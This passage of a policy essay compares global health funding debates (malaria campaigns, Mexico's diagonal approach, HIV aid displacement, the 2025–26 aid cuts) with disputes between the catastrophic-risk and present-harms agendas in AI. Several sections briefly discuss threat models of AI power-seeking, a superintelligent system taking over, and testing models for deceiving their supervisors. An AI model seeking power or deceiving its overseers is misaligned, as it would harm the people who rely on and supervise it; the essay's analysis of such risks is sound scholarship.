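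Lack of money is a rival explanation for malaria's return. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 75 resurgences in 61 countries and found that writers had attributed 68 of them at least partly to weakened malaria programmes, most often for lack of funds. In India, DDT supplies fell more than 30% short in 1965–66, after American aid ended. The evidence is uneven, since only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with detailed analysis. But the pattern fits the biology, because when people stop suppressing malaria, it returns to the level that the local climate, mosquitoes and living conditions allow. On this reading, poor countries needed permanent malaria programmes, which are not the same as general clinics.

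Brazil's experience raises doubts about the horizontal approach. In the 1970s its public campaigns agency combined malaria work with other programmes, and malaria rose, even in places where transmission had stopped. According to *A historical perspective on malaria control in Brazil*, the merger reduced the resources available for malaria, though settlers were also moving into the Amazon at the time. China's experience supports the horizontal approach. It eliminated malaria from most of its territory with local services that found and treated cases, and used campaigns mainly against local outbreaks. Nájera and colleagues conclude that lasting elimination over a wide area needs such services, while a disciplined campaign is best for a sudden outbreak. The malaria record supports their view that permanent staff must look for cases, but gives little reason to think general clinics without money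 set aside for malaria would have done better.

### The argument for present harms

Advocates of the present-harms agenda make a similar case for courts, inspectors and regulators. AI already causes harm, and officials can often establish the facts without a forecast. A labour inspector who suspects that scheduling software has cheated a warehouse worker can compare the hours on the rota with those on the payslip. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, point out that experts had warned of present risks for many years before Hinton warned of future ones. They ask the public to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". AI researchers writing in The Conversation likewise describe a decade of risks from automated decisions in fields from social media to the labour market.

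These harms often fall on people with little power to resist them. A tenant seldom chooses the software that screens her, and may never learn why it turned her down. She could also lose a job to a biased hiring system and be arrested after a faulty face match, much as a patient can have several illnesses at once. An agency that dealt only with superhuman AI would have to send her elsewhere. A court or an equality regulator could help her now, because laws against discrimination apply however the landlord made the decision. Measures such as transparency and accountability, which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" colleagues called for in 2023, would make such cases easier to prove.

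One argument against concentrating on extinction is that the risk rests on forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% had contradictory conclusions. The two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they differ on how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. However, forecasts and causal claims also divided the speakers on jobs, which critics of the extinction debate list among the more pressing risks. Reliance on forecasts therefore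 clearly distinguishes extinction from a wrongful arrest, but much less clearly from mass unemployment.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) disputes a common argument for forecasting catastrophe, which is that advanced AI systems will seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful, but denies that this shows AI systems would disempower humanity to get it. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

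That answer shows that the model could state the objection, which is weak evidence about how a far more capable system would act. Thorstad is also criticizing particular proofs, and a risk can be real even if nobody has proved it. But he is right that governments should ask for a strong argument before they base policy on a risk. His examples of such policy are the international summit that the British prime minister called in 2023 and a California bill aimed largely at existential risks. He adds that doubts about distant threats make work on other causes, such as poverty and global health, more attractive.

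The other complaint is that talk of extinction benefits the companies. Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR develop this argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, treating predictions of doom and promises of abundance as two kinds of hype. The editors of Nature had made a similar case in June 2023, in the editorial that Price criticised. In an extract on the AI Now Institute's website, the editors write that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes nations race to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. They also object that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told Nature that industry letters limit "who counts as an expert".

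*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, argues that if the people who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Some of the people most worried about extinction, including Bensinger and Christiano, have since moved towards that conclusion. But the companies are still building, so the challenge to their leaders is still fair.

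### The distraction claim as a testable claim

The claim that catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms is hard to test in its usual form, because public interest in AI has grown so much that both could gain attention even if one held the other back. A more exact version is that when attention to catastrophic risk rises, present harms receive less attention, money or regulatory action than they otherwise would have. This could happen in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

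- **Finite attention:** if newspapers and ministers can follow only so much, coverage and hearings about present harms should dip, or grow more slowly, when warnings of extinction are most prominent.
- **Finite budgets:** a foundation that starts to fund work on extinction may take the money from its grants on discrimination. Those grants should then shrink at the same foundation.
- **Capture by industry:** companies may prefer to discuss future systems because rules about them cost little today. In that case, governments that consult companies about future dangers should end up with weaker rules on present conduct, even if attention and budgets for both agendas are growing.

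Any of these mechanisms could operate without the others. None depends on whether the risk of extinction is real, since a company can profit from an accurate warning. Displacement can also favour the general cause. When the malaria campaign failed, UNICEF and other agencies moved their support from malaria to general health programmes, and the loss of funding contributed to severe malaria epidemics in the 1970s.

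### Price's reply

Critics of the distraction claim usually begin by saying that people can worry about both. Brauner and Chan (2023) make this argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, compare the opposite view to thinking that we must stop walking to chew gum. They also point out that the problems are connected. For example, if algorithms that addict people to their devices are worsening a mental health crisis, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat. This is a good answer to the claim that concern about one risk excludes concern about the other, but a minister may still have time for only one AI bill. Price accepts that money and time are limited, but thinks that a single community would use them more efficiently.

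Price's main reply is the principle he illustrated with the Challenger disaster, that a very large loss is worth working to prevent even if it is improbable. He supports it with an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas about two kinds of mistake. Emergency room doctors test many healthy people with chest pain, because a needless test does little harm and a missed heart attack can kill. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks AI resembles the emergency room, and that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction must therefore meet a much higher standard of proof than people who want to study it.

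Price's comparison with the emergency room is a strong argument against ignoring the risk. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend, because the emergency room's policy makes sense only while needless tests are cheap. If the distraction claim is true, a false alarm about extinction diverts money and attention, partly from people who have already lost a job or a home to bad software. Acting on the alarm might still be worthwhile, given what is at stake. But if the two agendas draw on different money and attention, a false alarm does those people little harm, and the comparison holds.

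## The case for combining the two

Some health planners and AI researchers reject the choice because they think the two kinds of work depend on each other, or would if they were better organised. Health has the longer record of combining them, because Mexico spent 25 years building general care on top of its vaccination campaigns.

### The diagonal approach

Sepúlveda, Bustreo and colleagues (2007) call the choice between vertical and horizontal programmes a false dilemma in *Aumento de la sobrevida en menores de cinco años en México*, because a country needs both. Frenk (2007) makes the same argument in *Tender puentes* for the diagonal approach, in which work on a few priorities drives improvements to general services. Frenk was Mexico's health minister when the country adopted the insurance scheme he describes, so he was defending his own policy.

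Treating cleft lip and palate shows why a narrow goal may need wider services. A visiting surgical team can close a child's lip in one operation, but the child may also need speech therapy, dental work and another operation after the team leaves. Patel, Hoyler and colleagues (2012), in *An Opportunity for Diagonal Development in Global Surgery*, report that mission groups offering follow-up care reach only 5% to 35% of their patients with it. They want missions to train local surgeons, anaesthetists and speech therapists, who could also treat people without clefts. A diagonal programme makes these wider benefits a main aim, rather than the by-product they sometimes are in a vertical programme.

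### From vaccination days to health insurance

Mexican hospitals began giving oral rehydration salts to children with diarrhoea in 1984. Until 1985 public clinics vaccinated children only when mothers asked. The government then held a polio vaccination day, and by 1988 had extended it to whole weeks. In 1989 and 1990 a measles epidemic caused more than 70,000 cases and 6,000 deaths, mainly among malnourished young children in the countryside. A survey of a quarter of a million households in 1990 found that only 42% of children aged one to four had received all their vaccines. The government responded with a universal vaccination programme and a computer record for each of almost 12 million children. Coverage passed 92% within three years.

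In 1993 the vaccination weeks became National Health Weeks. Twice a year, health workers took vaccines to homes, schools and clinics, and on the same visits promoted rehydration salts and gave out deworming drugs. In areas where many children lacked vitamin A, they also gave large doses of it. After cholera reached Mexico in 1991, the authorities had chlorinated water and banned the use of sewage to irrigate vegetables, which also helped against other kinds of diarrhoea.

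From 1997 the Mexican programme Progresa, later called Oportunidades, paid cash to poor mothers who kept their children in school and attended clinics regularly. The clinics offered a package of 13 basic services. Frenk writes that families spent much of the cash on treating illnesses outside the package, while half of all families had no health insurance. In 2004 the government therefore started Seguro Popular, a public insurance scheme that covered more than 250 services. It planned to enrol 12 million families by 2010 and to raise public health spending by one percentage point of national income. States received federal money according to how many families they enrolled, instead of a fixed subsidy for their clinics.

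Sepúlveda and colleagues give these death rates for children under five, per 1,000 live births:

| Year | All causes | Diarrhoea | Lower respiratory infections | Suffocation and injury at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 64.3 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| 1990 | 44.2 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 2000 | 28.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| 2005 | 23.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

### What caused the fall?

Sepúlveda and colleagues, several of whom worked for the health ministry, say they cannot prove the programme caused the fall in child mortality. The rate had already dropped by a fifth between 1980 and 1985, before most of the programme existed, and it fell by 14% to 24% in each later five-year period. The share of women aged 15 to 49 who had finished secondary school also rose, from 5.8% to 29.1%, and child mortality was more closely correlated with women's schooling than with any other factor the researchers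 measured.

The timing of the fall in diarrhoea deaths fits the programme better. Deaths fell by 24% between 1980 and 1985 but by 61% between 1990 and 1995, when the vaccination drive, the clean water measures and the health weeks all began. Yet Peru achieved a similar fall without a diagonal approach. According to *Drivers of the progress achieved by Peru in reducing childhood diarrhoea mortality*, its diarrhoea death rate fell from 23.3 per 1,000 in 1980 to 5.4 in 1996 under vertical programmes with their own budgets and targets. That is a drop of 77% in 16 years, compared with 82% in 15 years in Mexico.

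The case for adding general services is stronger for deaths at birth. Vaccines and rehydration salts cannot help a newborn who is not breathing. That baby needs a trained midwife and perhaps a hospital nearby. The death rate from suffocation and injury at birth barely changed for 20 years, then fell by 22% between 2000 and 2005. A government programme launched in 2001 had equipped 265 clinics and hospitals, and the share of births attended by trained staff had risen from 69% to 91%. This evidence, too, rests only on timing, but it fits what one would expect if campaigns had already dealt with the deaths they can prevent.

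The cash payments have the best evidence, because researchers randomly assigned 347 communities to join at once or a year later. After a year, 44.3% of the young children they followed in the early communities had anaemia, compared with 54.9% in the later ones. The mortality figures give the insurance scheme the least support, since nearly nine tenths of the fall in mortality came before 2000.

Mexico's approach also has critics who favour a more thoroughly horizontal one. A critique on the website of the children's rights network CRIN accuses the government of using the language of Alma-Ata while creating "social dependency rather than social empowerment". On this view, the health weeks and cash payments relieve poverty temporarily but do not address its causes.

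### Diagonal financing and relabelling

Mexico's ministry could decide for itself what to add to a vaccination week, but poorer countries often depend on donors who give money for one disease. The Global Fund has tried diagonal financing, which applies the diagonal approach to a donor's grants. Mutabazi, Zarowsky and Trottier (2017) explain in *The impact of programs for prevention of mother-to-child transmission of HIV* that money for one disease can then subsidise other programmes and the health system as a whole. Gorik Ooms and colleagues see diagonal financing as a step towards paying for general services directly, according to *What can global health institutions do to help strengthen health systems* (Balabanova, McKee and colleagues, 2010).

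The main objection is that donors often call their usual work "integration" or "health system strengthening". Balabanova and colleagues distinguish real strengthening from "partial" strengthening, in which an agency supports only the functions that its own activities need. For example, motorbikes for delivering HIV drugs help the HIV programme, while a better national system for buying and delivering drugs would help every patient. The two are easy to confuse because, as Mutabazi and colleagues point out, there is no internationally recognised definition of integrated care. Activists in the People's Health Movement complain that donors' interests have dominated the whole discussion of strengthening health systems.

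One sign that a donor has really joined the general service is that it accepts the ministry's own reports. In the late 1990s, as donor projects in Tanzania multiplied, the government had to prepare 2,400 reports a quarter and its senior officials hosted 1,000 meetings a year, although total aid had hardly changed. Targets matter too, because if a grant pays for a laboratory technician but its targets cover only HIV tests, her manager has a reason to fill her spare hours with more HIV tests. Balabanova and colleagues note that, by 2010, applications to the Global Fund aimed mainly at strengthening health systems had seen limited success.

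Diagonal financing therefore needs a disease target that the country can meet only by improving services that other patients also use, and a donor willing to pay for those patients' use. Where a mobile team can meet the target alone, as with much vaccination, calling the program diagonal adds little.

### More than two camps

Mexico's ministry ran both campaigns and clinics, but nobody runs both AI agendas, so combining them depends on people who often distrust each other. Bristow and colleagues think that describing the debate as two camps makes this distrust worse. People also disagree about whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, whether AI companies hold too much power and how soon AI will do most paid work, and their answers need not match either camp. Security specialists, open-source developers and regulators often fit neither. Political scientists regard sorting people into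 exclusive groups as a risk factor for destructive conflict. Bristow and colleagues therefore encourage "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side when they share its view.

Better manners would make cooperation easier, but the choice between the two causes would remain unless the other disagreements were small. Bristow and colleagues describe a large one. Many people on the catastrophic-risk side expect that someone will eventually be able to build AI that nobody can control, while many on the present-harms side think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. A funder in the first group may regard work on bias as futile in the face of a catastrophe, even if the two groups share many views about open models.

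Some AI ethics researchers object to any attempt to bridge the two sides, because they do not accept that both have something of value. Others would cooperate if the catastrophic-risk side first admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Bristow and colleagues believe that the outright opponents are a minority, but they cite no survey. The others' condition seems reasonable, since a person can admit that companies profit from a warning and still think it is true.

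### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

A more ambitious argument is that the two sides are worried about different stages of the same process. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could end civilisation. In the "decisive" one, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. In the "accumulative" one, many smaller harms weaken institutions over years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since it results from many emissions that are each minor.

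Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and used them to attack power and communication networks. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread, and false stories that people already believe make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

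This account requires the damage to build up faster than societies can repair it, and the collapse to be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is evidence only that a shock can spread quickly. The world's economies and governments survived it, which counts a little against a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh also leaves the critical thresholds for later research, and offers the scenario as an illustration without estimating its probability.

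People who focus on catastrophic risk can reply that reducing present harms would not be enough, because a superintelligent system could take over even a society with honest newspapers and full employment. Kasirzadeh largely accepts this and proposes both central international oversight of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, and a network of sector regulators who share data on how harms combine. Governments would still have to divide money between the two.

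The trouble for the present-harms side is that the account justifies concern about social harms by their potential to contribute to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh says that not all of them could. A hiring program that shuts out a small minority for decades might never destabilise anything, so it would rank low on a list of harms ordered by their contribution to collapse, but the people it shuts out would still have a claim to help.

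### One field for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would settle the matter by defining AI safety broadly, to cover harm of every size. They ask which definition would best explain what existing safety research has in common and do most to reduce harm, and do not claim that everyone already uses the term this way.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a definition of AI safety limited to future catastrophes does badly on both counts. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models, and present and catastrophic harms often have a common source. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it was trained on. The narrow definition also encourages gatekeeping, because if two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that linked its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. Harding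 and Kirk-Giannini want shared conferences, funders who accept proposals that never mention extinction, and AI companies without separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Judging every project on its merits would end the automatic priority of work on catastrophes, and they suspect that such work would not then come first. But a fair comparison would be hard to make if, as they also argue, technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A committee that ranked proposals by demonstrated results would then tend to choose work on existing systems, for the same reason that Walsh and Warren put malaria above Lassa fever. Work on controlling systems more capable than any yet built, the hardest part of the catastrophic problem, could slip down the list because nobody can show results in advance.

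The broad definition also leaves out research that matters to many critics of AI companies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that much research on power and legitimacy, and on justice for people already harmed, falls outside AI safety because its purpose is not to reduce harm. In 2023, Amba Kak complained about who counts as an expert. The merged field would include her research on bias but treat her main question as belonging to another field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly address her complaint, since they want experts on social harms to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

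### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reason

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask for much less. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They suit cases where a decision is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

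Stix and Maas suggest four areas where this could work in AI:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse;
- international rules on military AI;
- protection of public debate from disinformation;
- limits on tools that companies or governments use to steer people's behaviour.

In the last of these, one side worries about surveillance and manipulation now, and the other worries that a future government could use such tools to make its own values permanent, so both could vote for the same limits.

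Stix and Maas base their case for a united front on history. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few concrete goals and helped to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, Stix and Maas argue, missed a chance to influence policy. Three chosen examples cannot show how often unity succeeds. The scientists who opposed missile defences also shared an understanding of nuclear deterrence, not only a policy.

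The strongest objection from the catastrophic-risk side is that none of the four areas covers how to control a superintelligent system, or whether to let anyone build one. An agenda limited to points everyone agrees on will leave out the proposals that one side considers most urgent and the other considers fantasy. This is a good reason not to limit work to the shared agenda. Stix and Maas do not propose such a limit, and they expect some projects to matter to only one group.

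People who work on present harms have a different fear, that others will use their names and findings to support a cause they reject. This fear had some basis in 2023, when the pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots". Even if an agreement leaves out the reasons for a policy, journalists and ministers will ask for them, and extinction makes a better headline than audits. The objection is weaker when each group publicly states its own reasons and endorses only the policy.

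Stix and Maas also warn that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, and can cut short a discussion that might have led both sides to a better policy. They advise tying each agreement to a specific measure, such as a certification scheme with named tests, because a principle like "responsible AI" commits nobody to anything. Even a named measure may only postpone the argument. Suppose a legislature requires certificates for new models and pays for ten tests. Someone must decide how many of the ten will look for discrimination against job applicants and how many for signs that a model is deceiving its supervisors.

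## Does money for one come out of the other?

If a legislature pays for ten AI tests, each test for deception leaves one fewer for discrimination. Most donors have no such fixed total. They may give more to health because AIDS alarms them, move money from one disease to another, or do both in the same year. Researchers can use decades of aid records to tell which happened, but for AI they have mostly funding announcements.

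### Shares and dollars

Suppose a donor gives a country $10 million for HIV and $10 million for clinics, and a year later gives $30 million and $15 million. The clinics' share has fallen from a half to a third, but they have 50% more money. In *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011) looked for losses in dollars rather than in share. In a working paper of the same title, Lordan and colleagues distinguish "share displacement" from "dollar displacement" and prefer the latter because shares must add up to 100%, so when HIV's share rises some other share has to fall, even if its funding grows.

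Dollar amounts can mislead as well. If the donor would have given the clinics $25 million had AIDS never appeared, the clinics lost $10 million, even though their budget rose by $5 million that year. If the donor's parliament increased the aid budget only because of AIDS, the clinics got the extra $5 million because of the epidemic. Accounts do not record what would have happened otherwise, so researchers have to infer it.

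### HIV aid from 1992 to 2005

Jeremy Shiffman, a health policy scholar, made the best-known attempt to answer this question in *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (2008). He used donor governments' reports to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official aid statistics. In these records, "population" mainly means family planning.

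| Annual aid for health and population | 1992 | 2005 | Share in 1992 | Share in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | $213 million | $2.6 billion | 8% | 23% |
| All other causes | $2.56 billion | $8.49 billion | 92% | 77% |
| Population (part of "other causes") | $890 million | $887 million | 32% | 8% |
| Total | $2.8 billion | $11.1 billion | 100% | 100% |

From 1992 to 2005, HIV aid grew about twelvefold and aid for all other causes grew a little more than threefold. Donors added $8.3 billion to their annual total, with $2.4 billion going to HIV and $5.9 billion to everything else. The other causes lost share but received much more money, which was possible only because the total grew. If the total had stayed at its 1992 level while HIV took its 2005 share, the other causes would have received about $2.1 billion a year, 17% less than in 1992.

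Single years are unreliable for this calculation because a donor may record several years' promises at once. The Center for Global Development's *Is Donor Spending on AIDS a "Gross Misallocation of Resources"?* (2008), a blog post about Shiffman's paper, groups the years and puts HIV's share at about 5% in 1992–93 and 30% in 2003–05. If the total budget had been fixed, that rise would have cut funding for other causes by about 26%.

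Population aid is the category most likely to have been displaced. It stayed flat while the total quadrupled. But donors may have been losing interest in family planning anyway because of falling birth rates and American disputes over abortion. Shiffman thought displacement had probably occurred, but that growth in the total had reduced its effect.

The blog post points out that his data could not show what donors would have done without AIDS. They might have given the HIV money to other health work, or they might have paid less attention to health overall and given less to everything. Shiffman quotes a 2006 assessment by the Rwandan government, which called the share of aid going to HIV a "gross misallocation of resources" in a country where 3% of people were infected. That complaint depends on Rwanda being able to get the same money for something else, and nobody knows whether it could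 have.

Aid for general health services also grew more than any other category in absolute terms in 2003–05. That may reflect a few large promises that happened to fall in those years. Donors may also have increased this aid because they had noticed that HIV programmes work badly in places with poor clinics.

### Inside the countries that received the aid

A worldwide total can hide losses in particular places. Lordan, Tang and Carmignani, then economists at the University of Queensland, therefore compared countries. Their data covered aid that donors had actually paid out, where Shiffman's covered promises, and ran from 1991 to 2007. They chose 44 countries that had malaria and tuberculosis, more HIV deaths per person than the OECD average, and a smaller share of births attended by skilled staff than rich countries have. They sorted aid into HIV, malaria, tuberculosis, the health sector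 and everything else, and fitted the same equation to each of the last four:

log W(j,t) = b₁ log H(j,t) + b₂ log [H(t) − H(j,t)] + b₃ log H(j,t−1) + b₄ log [H(t−1) − H(j,t−1)] + b₅ log W(j,t−1) + controls + u(j) + v(t)

W(j,t) is the aid that country j receives in year t for a given cause, say malaria. H(j,t) is the country's HIV aid, and H(t) is the HIV aid that all countries receive together. If more HIV aid to Zambia goes with less malaria aid to Zambia, b₁ or b₃ will be negative, depending on whether the loss comes in the same year or the next. If HIV aid to other countries reduces malaria aid to Zambia, b₂ or b₄ will be negative. The b₅ term allows for inertia, since donors often commit money for several years. The controls are income per person and the country's income group. The term u(j) accounts for permanent differences between countries, and v(t) accounts for anything that affects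 all countries in the same year. The amounts are in logarithms, so the coefficients translate into percentages.

Lordan and colleagues found that a 1% rise in HIV aid to a country went with a 0.09% fall in aid for its health sector in the same year. This effect is small, since a country whose HIV aid doubled would lose about 6% of its health-sector aid, or $1.2 million if it had been receiving $20 million. They found no effect on tuberculosis aid, which makes sense because people with HIV are much more likely to develop active tuberculosis and donors seem to treat the two as one problem. They also found no effect on the "everything else" category, although a loss for one cause in that category could cancel a gain for another.

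The malaria result is much larger and much harder to believe. A 1% rise in HIV aid was supposedly followed a year later by an 11% fall in malaria aid, and by a 19% fall in the 29 countries where malaria was most common. Taken literally, the main estimate means that a 10% rise in a country's HIV aid would cut its malaria aid by almost two thirds, and a doubling would cut it by more than 99.9%. Yet HIV aid grew many times over in this period, and at the end of it donors were still paying for about half of all malaria work.

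The other estimates for the previous year's HIV aid are also out of proportion to those for the current year. The health sector figure is −3.6 against −0.09, and the tuberculosis figure is −1.1 against −0.01, although neither of the larger figures is statistically significant. This suggests that the previous year's aid entered the calculation on a different scale, in which case the 11% is a units error and is weak evidence about malaria. The abstract of the 2011 article in *Social Science & Medicine* still calls the malaria effect "large and worrying" but gives no number. The safest reading is that malaria programmes may have lost some funding where HIV aid grew fastest, but the amount is unknown.

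Lordan and colleagues found that their results barely changed when they accounted for how common each disease was. When they kept only the countries and years in which 1% or fewer of adults had HIV, none of the effects was statistically significant. They suggest that donors feel less pressure from the media to move money towards HIV in such places. The smaller sample could also explain the loss of significance, since the estimate for the health sector shrank from −0.09 to −0.04 but did not disappear.

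They also report that HIV aid to one country did not reduce other aid elsewhere, but their method could hardly have detected such a reduction. In any given year, total HIV aid is the same for every country, so the year term v(t) absorbs it, and what remains of the b₂ variable mostly duplicates the country's own HIV aid. The year term also absorbs worldwide growth in health aid, so the study can show that a country fell behind others but not whether AIDS brought new money into health. Shiffman's totals suggest that at least some of the money was new.

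Lordan and her colleagues wanted donors to reserve a fixed proportion of any new health aid for causes that compete badly with HIV, such as malaria, because a bigger budget alone might go mostly to HIV. The proposal makes sense if donors respond to publicity. But if the new money exists only because of HIV, the proposal could reduce total aid, since donors may keep the share they cannot spend on HIV.

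### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

Aid budgets have since fallen sharply, which allows a rough test in the opposite direction. If HIV programmes had been taking money from primary care, primary care might have got some of it back when those programmes were cut.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington keeps its own accounts of health aid, including private giving. Apeagyei, Bisignano and colleagues (2025) use them in *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* to estimate that the total fell from $80.3 billion in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to $49.6 billion in 2024 and $38.4 billion in 2025. They expected the United States to cut its contribution by two thirds, from $14.2 billion to $4.8 billion. The British, French and German governments also made cuts. According to *Financing the transition*, the US government cancelled about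 four in five of its 770 or so global health awards, which left $12.7 billion of commitments unpaid.

Little of this money seems to have moved to other kinds of health work. IHME's *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025) reports that the leading donors justified their cuts by saying they needed to spend more on defence and on resettling migrants at home. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (October 2026) likewise found that the big donors were prioritizing military spending. Private philanthropy stayed level, and by IHME's estimate the Gates Foundation overtook the US government as the largest single source of health aid.

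The best figures for a single disease are for HIV. *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, a report by the American health policy organisation KFF and UNAIDS, found that donor governments paid out $6.2 billion in 2025, down from $8.3 billion the year before. The United States accounted for the whole fall. All other governments together gave $1.6 billion in both years, so they did not make up for the US cut. They had halved their HIV funding since 2011, while the US share of the total rose from 59% to 74%. They may have felt able to rely on US funding, or they may simply have wanted to spend less, but either way HIV programmes came to depend heavily on one government.

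It is less clear whether HIV programmes lost a larger share of their funding than other health work. Think Global Health's *One year post USAID global health funding stuck in limbo* reports an IHME update of November 2025 in which HIV programmes lost the largest proportion. KFF, however, counted $4.6 billion in US payments for HIV alone, nearly as much as Apeagyei and colleagues had expected for all US health aid. Those payments fell by 31%, whereas US aid of every kind fell by 56.9%, according to the OECD (2026). The estimates differ partly because KFF used the US fiscal year, which began in October 2024, so its figures include more than three months before the new administration froze aid. IHME worked largely from announced budgets and cancelled awards.

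KFF notes that Congress kept approving HIV money at a steady level, though the administration had not paid out much of it. A bipartisan bill of January 2026 set aside $9.4 billion for global health, including $5.8 billion for HIV. HIV has its own programme and supporters in both parties, and it kept its place in the budget. This is some evidence that legislators were paying for HIV in particular and would not have given the same money to clinics.

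OECD forecasts seem at first to show the opposite, with donors cutting disease programmes much more than general services. OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that between 2024 and 2026 aid will fall by up to 59.6% for malaria control, 57.2% for tuberculosis, and 54.1% for population and reproductive health, which includes HIV. OECD's companion summary, *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026), says that the cut to population and reproductive health is over ten times the cut to general health in dollars.

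But these forecasts do not record any choice between the two. The OECD had no breakdown by sector for 2025, so it applied each donor's 2024 split to the donor's smaller 2025 total. If a government halved its aid budget, the forecast halves its malaria aid too. The only adjustment was to allow for the United States giving health a larger share of its aid. The forecast fall in malaria aid is therefore large because the countries making the largest cuts had paid for so much of it. The forecasts are a good guide to how exposed disease programmes were to the cuts. Real figures will replace them once the OECD publishes its detailed records for 2025, which it planned to do in December 2026.

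IHME reports that Australia raised its health aid by 2.6% to help Pacific and South-East Asian countries fill the gaps the Americans had left, and shifted money away from other organisations, including the Global Fund. This is a clear case of money for one use coming out of another, but it moved between places and institutions, for foreign policy reasons.

The cuts reached general services too. Apeagyei and colleagues expected total health spending to fall by an average of 6% in low-income countries between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.3% across all the countries they studied. Malawi and South Sudan get about 60% of their current health spending from abroad, and the OECD expects health aid from donor governments to fall by 50.8% in Malawi and 42.4% in South Sudan. In a World Health Organization survey of 108 country offices in March and April 2025, 70% reported disruptions to health services,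 according to Peoples Gazette's *70% of countries suffering health service disruptions after aid cuts* (2025). Some of the staff whom PEPFAR had paid also saw other patients, so a cut to a disease budget could close other services as well as HIV clinics.

Governments in poorer countries are replacing some of the money. Citizen Digital's *Global HIV funding slashed by a fifth last year* reports UNAIDS figures showing that domestic spending on HIV rose by 4% in 2025, to 60% of the total. KFF puts that total at $17.6 billion, so the rise was roughly $400 million, about a fifth of what donor governments withdrew. A health ministry that finds this money in its general budget may have less for its other clinics. Those clinics would then lose money because a disease programme had lost its funding, the reverse of what the Rwandan government complained about.

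The pressure will probably grow. By mid-January 2026 the United States had signed agreements with 15 African governments that tie its money to increases in their own health spending. In the first of these, it pledged about half of what the countries had received in 2024. Cullinan (2026), in *By 2030, US To Cut Health Funding To 18 Countries By 59%*, reports an analysis of the agreements by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, which calculated the 59% cut from levels before 2025.

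The effects on health are still uncertain. In September 2026 Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund, wrote in its *Progress Against the World's Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026) that the picture was "less alarming than we anticipated". Citizen Digital reported that new HIV infections and AIDS deaths in 2025 were the lowest in more than 30 years, though experts thought it was too early to see the full impact. The United States has not released its own HIV data, according to Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day*, so nobody can check what its remaining money achieves.

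So far, primary care has not visibly gained from the fall in HIV money. It may still have lost money when HIV funding rose, because a finance minister can cut clinic budgets when HIV funding rises and not restore them when it falls.

### Who pays for the two AI agendas

No organisation records AI grants under common headings as the OECD does for aid, so nobody can make a table like Shiffman's for AI. The existing figures mix money promised with money paid, and single calls for proposals with whole budgets.

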